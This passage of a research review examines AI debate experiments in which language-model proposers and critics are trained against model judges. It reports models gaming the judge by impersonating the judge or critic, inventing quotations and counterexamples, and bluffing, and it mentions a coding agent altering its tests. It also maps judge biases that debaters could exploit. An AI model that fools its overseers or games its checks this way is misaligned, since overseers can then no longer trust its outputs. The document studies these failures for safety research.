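The model may also have improved less at mathematics than its rising accuracy suggests. Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen3-30B-A3B could already solve most MATH problems, and think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Under such a limit, a capable model can become more accurate just by learning to reach its answer in fewer words. That would explain why accuracy rose in every run, including those without a critic.

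The restriction may have affected the critic too, since finding a subtle mistake can take a lot of reasoning and condemning an answer in general terms takes almost none.

The published curves come from one random seed and one dataset, though Wells and colleagues say their other runs were consistent with them. Repeating the runs is expensive because 100 steps of four-turn debate cost about $250, and a larger model could cost ten times as much. The researchers also worked more on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, and say they were to some extent aiming for a positive result. They did little to improve the Llama judge, and didn't test how the debaters were affected by a note in their prompts that encouraged them to seek the truth. They also didn't compare the trained critics with an untrained one. They therefore make no claim about which method is better.

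The evidence that critics can learn these habits is stronger, because a few clear cases are enough to show that they can. But we can't infer from them how often other training runs would produce the same habits.

### If only the proposer is used

One could argue that the critic's behaviour is irrelevant because people will use only the proposer's answers after training. Wells and colleagues consider this reasonable if one cares only about the proposer's accuracy, and Kenton and colleagues largely agree.

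But the critic's habits can eventually harm the proposer. Training rewards the critic each time the judge rejects another correct solution, which pushes it toward getting every solution rejected. The proposer would then have nothing to learn from. Proposer accuracy collapsed in the early runs where Kenton and colleagues didn't limit critique length. Accuracy kept rising in the runs by Wells and colleagues, but it might have stopped rising with more training.

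In self-play, the model that people end up using was also trained as the critic. Kenton and colleagues worry that a model often rewarded in training for getting around what its users want may come to act as though the ends justify the means. Their example is a coding agent that alters the tests it is supposed to pass. A critic rewarded for false accusations might learn a similar lesson and apply it when answering users. Neither team tested for this. Training the critic as a separate model would avoid the problem but double the memory needed for the weights.

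A critic could also be useful after training, for instance to warn users about mistakes in an answer, but not if it condemns every answer.

Developers might avoid all these problems by not training the critic. Arcadia Alignment tested critics using best-of-n on 28 programming, puzzle and proof questions. Adding a critic generally improved proposer accuracy, but selecting the most effective of ten critiques made no clear difference. Wells and colleagues note that this is evidence against the importance of adversarial training, which was a large part of the original case for debate. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary reinforcement learning runs that a frozen critic was no better than no critic. Their result is more relevant here because it comes from actual training, but neither experiment settles the question.

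### A test with very small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested a different game, prover-estimator debate. Its inventors wanted to stop a dishonest debater from hiding a flaw in a part of an argument that is too hard to check. One player, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the claim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough to check directly.

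Guan and Hou used QuALITY questions and 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama, with larger models checking the final claims. They trained the estimator to match those verdicts and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers. The abstract reports that the players either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play.

The results support only the second description. The prover's behaviour hardly changed during training, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have done about as well. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear improvement. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did not learn reliably either.

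They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can teach, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. But the prover received at most about 20 updates in the main run, and even the 3-billion-parameter version often broke claims into parts that had little to do with them. We can't learn from models this weak whether the game would reward honesty in players able to follow its rules. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about how capable debaters exploit judges.

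## Whether an opponent and a word limit stop the exploitation

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most thorough test of whether a critic reduces judge exploitation, training the same model with and without one. The model trained without a critic learned to fool the judge and became less accurate, while with a critic the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. But the researchers had to limit the length of critiques to get this result, and the gentler training they used for the debaters may explain part of it.

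### The models and the problems

The debater was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The frozen judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems came from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, and were split evenly between training and testing.

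On its own, the judge solved about 66% of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of the experiment a weaker model was judging a stronger one. The model in training also had a lot of room to improve, unlike the one trained by Wells and colleagues, which could already solve most of its problems.

The judge reasoned step by step before each of its eight votes. It was told to decide only whether the final answer was correct, ignore persuasive language, and reject solutions that cited advanced theorems without proof. In debates, it was also warned that the critic's job was to find flaws even in correct solutions.

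### Training against the judge alone

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. Accuracy on the test problems rose briefly, then declined. The model had started to write in an authoritative tone, take unjustified shortcuts, and declare problems flawed. It also wrote text that impersonated the judge or the absent critic. About 90% of solutions contained such text by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%.

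One of the published solutions is to a problem about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and the secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The model counted only the orders in which letter 9 arrives after lunch and is typed first, which gave it 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. If k of the first seven letters remain at lunch, letter 9 has k + 2 possibilities instead of one, and the correct total is 704.

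The model followed its wrong answer with a long imaginary review, in which the critic found no flaws and the judge found the logic sound. The real judge retraced the steps, accepted the assumption about letter 9, and ruled the answer correct. During training, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to about 500, although its weights never changed.

The prompt may have made impersonation easier. It described a debate between Alice (the proposer) and Bob (the critic) to the judge, even though Bob wasn't taking part, so a few approving remarks from "Bob" would fit the transcript. A prompt that didn't mention a debate might have prevented this trick, but probably not all exploitation, since Kenton and colleagues report that the model learned to exploit the judge in every setup they tried without an opponent.

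### Adding a critic

With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy rose more slowly but reached a higher peak and stayed close to it.

| What set the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 77.3% | 1 |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues call the two-point gain modest and consider the lasting plateau more useful, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

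Late in training, the proposer no longer impersonated anyone, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic conceded often at first and rarely by the end. Its two main tactics were pointing out steps the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which convinced the judge, and quibbling over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority.

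In one debate, the proposer needed the smallest value of an expression. It worked out a lower limit for one quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach that limit. The critic, limited to 100 words, objected that it couldn't. The judge checked this at length and correctly rejected the answer. In another debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself over a special case, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection. The researchers chose these debates as illustrations, so they don't show how often the judge was this careful.

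The two-point gain is less certain than it appears in the table. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, while the four with a critic included three different word limits and one different prompt. Kenton and colleagues combined the four after checking that the runs with different word limits behaved alike. For each run, they reported test accuracy over the stretch of training where it was highest. Choosing the best stretch makes every method look slightly better than it is. It may inflate debate's score the most, because a long plateau offers more stretches to choose from.

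They put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Their figures imply a difference of about three standard errors. If the attempts carried only a quarter as much information as independent ones, the difference would be one and a half standard errors and the probability about 93%. The 45% figure is even less certain because it also depends on a single RLVR run. The share would be 37% if that run had peaked one point higher and 57% if it had peaked one point lower.

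### Could gentler training explain the difference?

Kenton and colleagues trained debate at a quarter of the learning rate they used without a critic, to keep training stable with two players. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's weights. Only about half of each debate batch trained the model as the proposer, the role that writes solutions. By a rough estimate, each debate step moved the proposer only an eighth to a quarter as far as a step without a critic.

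If the runs were equally long, the end of debate training would then correspond to a point between 12.5% and 25% of the way through training without a critic. About 90% of solutions contained impersonations by 30% of the way through training without a critic. So the debate runs may have ended before the proposer had trained enough to develop the same habits, and the critic might have done little to prevent them.

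The higher peak is evidence against this explanation. If gentler training had only slowed the proposer down, accuracy should have peaked later but at the same height. But the gain was only two points, and a lower learning rate can improve a model's best accuracy by itself, since smaller updates are less likely to overshoot.

The plateau also suggests that the proposer had stopped changing much. To check, the researchers had proposers and critics from slightly different points in training compete. Later proposers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same proposer until about 25%. After that, neither side improved consistently. But these opponents were only 5% of training apart and the learning rate was low, so they may have been too similar for slow changes to show up.

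The critic did learn to attack correct solutions in these runs, so the training was strong enough to teach some habits aimed at the judge. This doesn't show how quickly the proposer would have learned such habits.

One way to separate the explanations is to measure how far the model has moved instead of counting steps. Wang did this for judges of different strengths, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. He recorded when a judge had gone 30% of the way from its initial rate of accepting wrong answers to accepting all of them. A 3-billion-parameter judge reached this point 2.6 times sooner than a 7-billion-parameter one in steps, and 2.3 times sooner in divergence. The two judges were assessing different models, and only half of the runs with the larger judge had divergence measurements. Still, the similar ratios suggest that the smaller judge was easier to fool, and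 not just that the model it was judging changed faster.

Kenton and colleagues don't report a similar comparison, or a run without a critic at the lower learning rate. Until someone does one of these, gentler training remains a plausible explanation for much of the delay, though it explains the higher peak less well.

### What the word limit does

After long critiques made the proposer's accuracy collapse in early runs, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length to look for a mistake.

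All three limits prevented the collapse. With a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debates, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. The researchers don't report how much longer critiques could get before the collapse returned.

The word limit prevents the critic from using the judge's length bias but doesn't remove the bias. It also doesn't restrict tone. Kenton and colleagues describe critics that used bold type and capital letters and demanded a verdict against the proposer because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". The normal judge seems to have coped with this at the word limits they tested. But they think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them, and each new bias might need its own restriction.

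The limit also has a drawback, because some mistakes are hard to explain in 150 words, especially to a judge that couldn't have found them itself. A critic that finds a subtle error may have to leave out the explanation that would convince the judge, or choose a simpler objection. This may be one reason debate didn't match RLVR's accuracy, although Kenton and colleagues say they don't know why it didn't.

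### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

In a second set of runs, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. The judge was then unlikely to solve the problems itself, so it had to rely more on the debaters' arguments. The researchers compared training without a critic, with a critic, and with a critic followed by a reply from the proposer.

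Without a critic, the model exploited the weakened judge even faster than the normal one. Adding a critic improved both the MCC and the proposer's accuracy, and adding the reply improved them further. With the critic and reply, the proposer's accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched its accuracy under the normal judge with a critic. The MCC started lower but fell at about the same rate, so Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from a reply.

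The critics in these runs mostly bluffed. When there was no reply, they often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, emphasising these claims with bold type and capital letters. Their valid objections were mostly about copying errors. The weakened judge was easily swayed. A program like the one in the QuALITY debates could have caught the invented quotations by comparing them with the full solution, but it couldn't have caught false claims about the algebra.

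A proposer that can reply has a chance to expose a bluff. In one debate, the critic told the judge to look carefully at a derivative without saying what was wrong with it. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the solution. The judge generally paid more attention to the mathematics when the proposer could reply. But the replies also became more manipulative over time, using bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic.

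The reply may have helped partly because it gave the proposer the advantage of speaking last. The critics had been persuading this judge to reject correct solutions, so a shift back towards the proposer could raise the MCC even if the reply's content didn't help the judge. The judge was instructed to ignore the speaking order, but it's not clear that it did. In the four-turn debates run by Wells and colleagues, where the critic spoke last, the judge became less accurate.

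Adding a reply also weakens the training signal, because the first solution is then one of three turns and only about a third of the batch trains the model to write solutions. This is a much smaller change than the fourfold cut in the learning rate, and it probably explains less of the benefit.

The researchers also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. The critic invented arithmetic errors, the judge often believed it, and the MCC was lower than with a normal critic. The proposer still reached about the same peak accuracy, so the judge evidently still rewarded correct solutions more often than wrong ones.

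### Other attempts

Kenton and colleagues tried two ways to make the judge harder to exploit without adding a critic, and neither worked. One was the pairwise comparison described earlier, which trained the model more efficiently to produce solutions the judge preferred, but the judge preferred some solutions for reasons other than correctness.

The other was to make the proposer write its solution as a series of short, numbered steps, so the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. The researchers speculate that keeping to the format took some of the model's capacity away from the mathematics. Within debate, they also tried letting the judge declare a draw, which did no better than having no critic and may have done worse.

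Even a critic rewarded for leading the judge to the truth learned to do so only slowly, as described earlier, perhaps because the judge was too reluctant to change its mind. Carro and colleagues' finding that people correct their judgments through debate but weaker AI models don't fits this explanation. If honest persuasion is this hard, the ordinary reward may favour bluffing. The difficulty would also limit how much the proposer can learn from debate, since the judge would keep accepting answers that the critic had correctly identified as wrong.

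### Does the critic need to be trained?

Training the critic makes the word limit necessary, so a critic that worked without training would be a simpler solution. The evidence conflicts on whether training is needed. Arcadia Alignment found no measurable benefit from optimising a critic. Kenton and colleagues found that frozen critics did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic has to be trained along with the proposer.

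Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n selection on 28 questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually got wrong. In the main experiment, they proceeded as follows:

1. Sonnet wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution.
2. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, read each solution with each critique and gave a probability that the solution was correct.
3. For an unoptimised critic, a solution's score was its average probability over all the critiques. For an optimised critic, the average gave more weight to the critiques that lowered the probability most, as if the critic had picked the best of ten.
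4. Selection among the solutions then favoured those with the highest scores, as if the proposer had picked the best of up to 20.

Including the 20 replies to each critique, this took about 52,500 pieces of text and $500 per question, which is why there were so few questions.

On programming questions, accuracy fell when solutions were selected with the judge alone, and adding an unoptimised critic stopped the fall. On visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, selection with the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points, and debate raised it further. On both, debate also beat a control in which the proposer simply had more tokens to think with. On formal proofs, the control did better than debate, and adding a reply lowered accuracy.

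The proposer had the same number of draws with and without a critic, so weaker optimisation can't explain why the critic prevented the fall in accuracy on programming questions. This makes it more likely that the critic, and not just gentler training, contributed to the DeepMind results, although the evidence comes from only ten programming questions.

Optimising the critic gave no overall benefit, but the effect varied by question. On five of the ten programming questions, choosing the most effective critiques helped, because the stronger critiques contained a numerical counterexample, a specific input on which the program fails. On another question, even the strongest critique had no working counterexample, and choosing the most persuasive one lowered accuracy.

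In one example, the proposer's program used a wrong formula for the average length of a random walk. A weak critique miscalculated a small case and concluded that the formula happened to work there, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique used the same case and claimed that the formula gave 6 when the true answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The formula does give 6, but the true answer is 5. The judge reached the right verdict by relying on a number it hadn't checked, and might have accepted an invented counterexample to a correct program just as readily.

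The two groups may disagree because of what the proposer can learn. In best-of-n, the proposer always chooses from the same pool of solutions, so it can't develop new ways around a fixed critic. In reinforcement learning, it has thousands of updates to learn what the critic misses.

*RLAC*, in which an external validator checks the critic's objections, provides some evidence for this. On programming tasks, the share of a fixed critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds of training. For a critic trained along with the generator, the share stayed above 39%. In biography writing, the generator trained against a fixed critic learned to state fewer facts, which gave the critic less to attack. It made 17.8 correct claims per biography, compared with 21.6 for the one whose critic was also trained.

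Training the critic had little effect on the final programs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 test problems, the generator trained with the fixed critic solved 92.1% and the one trained with the learning critic solved 93.3%, a difference of two problems. The validator also kept the trained critic from relying on false objections. If a judge can be persuaded to accept false objections, training the critic could do more harm than it does in *RLAC*.

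The experiments also differed in how many critiques each solution received. In a follow-up analysis posted with the results from Arcadia Alignment, most of the benefit came from averaging the judge's scores over many critiques, and very little from selecting the strongest ones, except on programming questions with a reply. In the DeepMind runs, the judge voted after a single critique of each solution. A single critique from an untrained critic may miss the mistake or complain about the wrong step, and a score based on it is much noisier than an average over 50. This noise partly averages out over a long training run, so it probably explains only part of the disagreement.

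The critics may also have differed in quality. Arcadia Alignment used the same strong model for proposer and critic, and forbade the critic to concede. Kenton and colleagues describe their frozen critics only as models accessed through an API, and don't say how they prompted them. If they used the "Honest Broker" prompt, the frozen critics may often have confirmed wrong solutions, as the trained critics often conceded early in training.

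Best-of-n selection may also have been too weak to reveal the benefit of a trained critic. Choosing the best of 20 moves a model's outputs by about 2 nats, while the models in the comparison by Wang had moved between 5 and 16 nats by the time their judges were 30% fooled. This comparison is rough because the two methods use up the distance differently. Arcadia Alignment also suspects that a better critic may help only once the proposer has learned to beat an ordinary one. Its measurements were too noisy to rule out a small benefit, and it doesn't claim that optimising the critic is useless.

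The evidence from Kenton and colleagues is very thin, since they report the frozen-critic runs in a single sentence. The best explanation at present is that a frozen critic helps until the proposer learns to get around it. Testing this would require training proposers against a strong frozen critic that isn't allowed to concede, giving each solution several critiques, and comparing the results with those from a trained critic at the same learning rate.

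## Changing the judge

A critic and a word limit change only what the judge reads. Developers can also have the judge read each debate twice, replace it with a stronger model, retrain it, add more judges, or use human judges. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from experiments that did not train debaters, including the studies of panels and human judges. These experiments measure how accurate the verdicts are before any debater has been rewarded for changing them, so the effect of training debaters against these judges mostly has to be inferred.

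### Judging both orders

Position bias is the easiest bias to remove, by averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders.

In this invented example, the judge's score for debater A is

$$s = t + b\,(L_A - L_B) \pm p$$

As before, t is the truth term, b is the strength of the length bias, and L is the length of each argument. The new term p is added if the judge reads A first and subtracted if it reads A second. Suppose t is 1 (because A is right), p is 0.5, and b is 0.5 per 100 words. The table gives the probability that the judge picks A.

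| | A read first | A read second | Average | Judge with no position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments of equal length | 82% | 62% | 72% | 73% |
| B writes 300 words more | 50% | 27% | 38% | 38% |

Averaging the judge's verdicts from before and after the sides are swapped removes nearly all of the position bias but none of the length bias. It also doesn't remove bias from tone, invented citations or anything else that stays in the text after the swap.

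If the judge only names a winner, a verdict that changes when the two sides swap order gives each side half a point, and neither learns much from it. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that four language models kept 77% to 82% of their verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench when the answers were swapped, so about a fifth changed.

The method doubles the number of verdicts. Choosing one order at random for each debate avoids this and gives the same average reward, but with more noise.

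Swapping the order stops debaters from exploiting it, but they might still learn to make debates confusing. Judges seem to rely on position most when they can't tell which answer is better, and a debater that would lose a clear debate gains from a split verdict. Swapping also isn't an option in a proposer-critic debate.

### A stronger judge

A stronger judge should be harder to mislead in several ways. In Wang's experiment, the larger of the two Qwen judges ended up accepting far fewer wrong answers. But Yang and colleagues found that stronger models are often no fairer when judging their own work. A stronger judge also makes every verdict more expensive, and none may exist if the model being trained is already the best available.

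Elasky and colleagues studied what a weaker judge needs in order to benefit from a critic. They used 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. In all five pairings, the debater was better at solving the problems than the judge. The procedure was as follows:

1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic reads it and decides whether to agree or disagree.
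3. Both sides give two speeches, writing at the same time in each round.
4. The judge decides whether the solution is correct, and the researchers compare the verdict with the answer key.

The baseline was a consultancy in which the proposer chose its own answer and defended it without a critic. Elasky and colleagues scored the judge with the macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones:

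$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN} + \frac{2TN}{2TN + FP + FN}\right)$$

A judge that accepts everything gets no credit for the second half. The table's last two columns show how often the judge worked through the solution itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
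|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row falls to 7.3 points, still clearly above zero. The last two rows show no significant effect.

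Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic was no better at this than a judge reading only the solution, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion without testing it. The judge's own problem-solving ability poorly predicted whether debate helped, as Gemini 3 Flash benefited even though it could solve very few of the puzzles.

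Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge. Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Debate helped mostly by getting the judge to reject more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, it lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rejection rate for correct solutions stayed about the same. For training, this is more useful than accepting more correct solutions, because accepting a wrong solution rewards a mistake.

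These critics had not been trained to win and could agree with the proposer. They erred mostly by approving wrong solutions, so a judge could safely trust their objections. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's. A judge that follows its critic this closely might also follow one that has learned to object to every solution, unless its own checking catches the false objections.

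That checking may weaken during training. In Kenton and colleagues' runs with a weakened judge, the judge's responses became shorter in every format, even when the proposer could reply to the critic. Shorter responses don't prove that the judge checked less, but they are a reason to measure checking throughout training, not just at the start.

When a judge is nearly as capable as the critic, the critic also has less to add, as happened with the Qwen judge in the experiment by Wells and colleagues.

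Better reasoning wouldn't fix every error, either. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues read 12 debates on TruthfulQA questions that their strongest judge had got wrong. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had interpreted it to suit its own answer. In two others, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. Only one of the 12 errors was a mistake in the judge's logic. People have the same weakness. According to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, dishonest human debaters in experiments at OpenAI in 2020 could win by using ambiguous language.

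### Retraining the judge

A frozen judge has the same weaknesses throughout training, so a trick that works once will keep working. Retraining the judge could remove the weaknesses as debaters find them. Developers would collect recent debates, label the correct side in each, train the judge on the labels, and continue training the debaters. In principle, this works against any bias, including one that nobody has identified, as long as the labels are right. The judge that Radhakrishnan trained alongside the debaters became more accurate, but its labels came from an answer key.

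Retraining the judge on its own verdicts would make the problem worse. The invented judge that accepts 85% of emphatic wrong answers would label those it accepts as correct, and retraining on those labels would teach it to keep accepting them. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research in which some biases seemed to intensify over repeated rounds of training.

A second language model could supply the labels, but this helps only where its errors differ from the judge's. If that model is also a much better judge, using it as the judge would be simpler, unless it is too expensive to run on every debate.

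An answer key would solve the labelling problem on the questions it covers, but developers could also use it to train the model directly with RLVR and skip the debate. Retraining the judge on those questions is worthwhile mainly if it also makes the judge harder to fool on questions without a key. The judge might instead learn which habits go with wrong answers on one kind of question and misjudge another kind.

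The remaining source of labels is people. Elasky and colleagues point out that human labels are expensive and that researchers usually collect them in advance, so the labels increasingly describe outputs unlike those the model now writes. In debate training, this delay gives debaters time to move on to a new trick. Elasky and colleagues add that methods for making machine labels more reliable often rely on human experts to write scoring criteria or select data.

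Even with good labels, retraining the judge changes the reward while the debaters are learning. A judge newly trained to mark down emphatic answers may start rejecting emphatic answers that are correct, which pushes debaters towards whatever style now scores well. With frequent retraining, each trick works for less time, but the judge needs a steady supply of new labels.

### Panels of judges

A panel of judges can cancel errors that its members don't share. If each judge is right 70% of the time and they err independently, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three judges and 87% with seven.

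But suppose every judge makes the same mistake on a fifth of the questions. To keep each judge's overall accuracy at 70%, assume each is right on 87.5% of the remaining questions, independently of the others.

| Number of judges | Independent errors | Shared blind spot on 20% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 7 | 87% | 80% |

With the blind spot, a panel of any size is right at most 80% of the time. Training could make the panel worse, because it rewards debaters for arguments that trigger the shared mistake. If debaters learned to trigger it on half of the questions, even a very large panel would be right only half the time.

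Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make the theoretical case for panels in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. They argue, as Carro and colleagues describe it, that systematic errors by a judge can let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury may reduce the risk. They also predict that if most members share a bias, majority voting will preserve the error and adding members won't help. They consider it crucial that a jury be accurate even on the worst claims a debater could find, which is much harder than being accurate on average.

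Different language models seem to share many errors. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) reports a December study in which Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 conference submissions. Together, the eight models agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers did, and they missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers found.

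In another part of the study, nine models decided whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 5.8% of papers when they read human reviews, and on 11.2% when they read AI reviews. The conferences had presumably relied on the human reviews, which explains some of the difference. The difference still suggests that what judges read can shift a whole panel's decisions in the same direction.

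#### Judges that discuss the verdict

Some panels let judges argue with one another before deciding. Ma and colleagues tested this on pairs of chatbot answers rather than on debates. One model gave a verdict, a second was encouraged to disagree and criticised it, and the first could then revise its verdict. The researchers changed the order of the answers, padded one of them, told the judges which answer most people preferred, or had them reason first, and measured how often the final verdict stayed the same.

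Verdicts became less stable after one round of discussion in all nine pairings of models. When DeepSeek-V3 argued with a copy of itself on MT-Bench, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after an order swap fell from 82% to 72%. Further rounds didn't restore it. Ma and colleagues conclude that discussion amplifies bias, but their measure doesn't separate bias from general instability. A critic told to disagree will make some verdicts change at random, and random changes lower the measured stability just as bias does.

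In a more stable arrangement, several models gave verdicts independently, and a "meta-judge" read them and either chose one or wrote its own. Stability was on average within about 2% of a single judge's, and larger pools showed less position bias. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own verdict from a pool of four, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after an order swap rose from 79% to 85% on the study's second dataset. The gains were mostly limited to position bias, which swapping the order addresses with less computation.

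#### A direct test with debates

Carro and colleagues had panels of people and panels of language models judge debates about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both a true and a false statement, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

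Debate raised the accuracy of individual people from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. The result for debate is encouraging but modest, because guessing would give 50%, and the debate group started about 10 points below the consultancy group and so had more room to improve.

Results for language models varied widely. Without any implanted belief, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not a significant change), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate may help most when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not much weaker. The larger models probably also knew many of the facts already, which left debate little to add.

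| Judges | Method | Accuracy before debate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| People | Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | Majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | Vote weighted by confidence | 52.5% | 55.3% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | Vote weighted by confidence | 63.1% | 62.1% |

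Voting produced significant gains for people. No panel method significantly improved the group accuracy of language models, and seven judges did no better than three.

Discussion without voting had mixed effects. In panels of seven drawn from different models, the accuracy of individual verdicts fell from 61.3% before the debate to 58.3% after it, then rose to 64.3% after discussion, an overall gain of only 3 points. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

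The copies of Claude Sonnet 4 also tended to follow the majority. Among judges who were outnumbered after the debate, those the researchers had told to hold the correct belief abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time. Those told to hold the mistaken belief adopted the right answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of three drawn from different models, the rates were 18.7% and 25.8%, respectively. The judges on those panels also had different personas, so the difference may not come from the models alone.

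This is weaker evidence against panels than it first appears. The researchers used prompts to give every panel member a correct or mistaken belief, and gave the mistaken side a majority of one in half of the panels. Voting could therefore hardly do much better than chance unless the debate changed some minds. The experiment tests whether debate can overcome an implanted error, not whether ordinary judges make better decisions together. It also didn't test independent votes by different models, which seems closest to what Voudouris and colleagues have in mind.

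#### What debaters could learn from a panel

*RoPoLL* combines the scores of several language-model judges using an average that tolerates corruption in up to half the panel. With a simple average, a single corrupted judge can shift the result without limit. The danger is smaller when judges vote yes or no, since one member of a panel of seven can then change the average by at most a seventh. Methods like *RoPoLL* do not help when most of the panel makes the same mistake.

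Training would probably push debaters to exploit those mistakes. A debater facing seven judges needs to persuade four, so a trick that works on only one model brings little reward. A trick that works on most models brings nearly as much reward as it would with a single judge. In Soumik's tests, for example, all five judges favoured markdown, four of them strongly. A panel of different models should therefore make the quirks of individual models less useful to debaters but leave shared biases exploitable. It also multiplies the cost of judging by the number of members.

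### People as judges

People also have biases, though they may not share all those of language models. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, 369 people judged debates about four detective stories. Their verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side whose style was altered to exploit a bias.

The 95% confidence interval for that shift runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for the individual styles were 11.1 points for padding, 9.2 for repeatedly returning to the first information given, 7.2 for jargon, and 7.1 for logical fallacies. None was statistically significant alone, and the study found no evidence that they differed from one another.

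The 8.6 points may overstate the effect of such styles, because Liu and colleagues used only altered debates that had already moved at least one language-model judge towards the altered side and none away from it. But this selection roughly imitates training, which also favours arguments that move a judge. The debaters were instructed to use these styles and had not learned them through training. A debater trained against people could find stronger or different tactics.

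Recognising the manipulation may help people resist it. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the altered side, and they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But participants tried to identify the altered side after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they already disbelieved it.

Speaking order may also affect people. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second, whereas language-model judges usually favor the last speaker. However, each story used only one order, so the real culprits may have been easier to identify in the two stories where the correct side spoke first than in the two where it spoke second.

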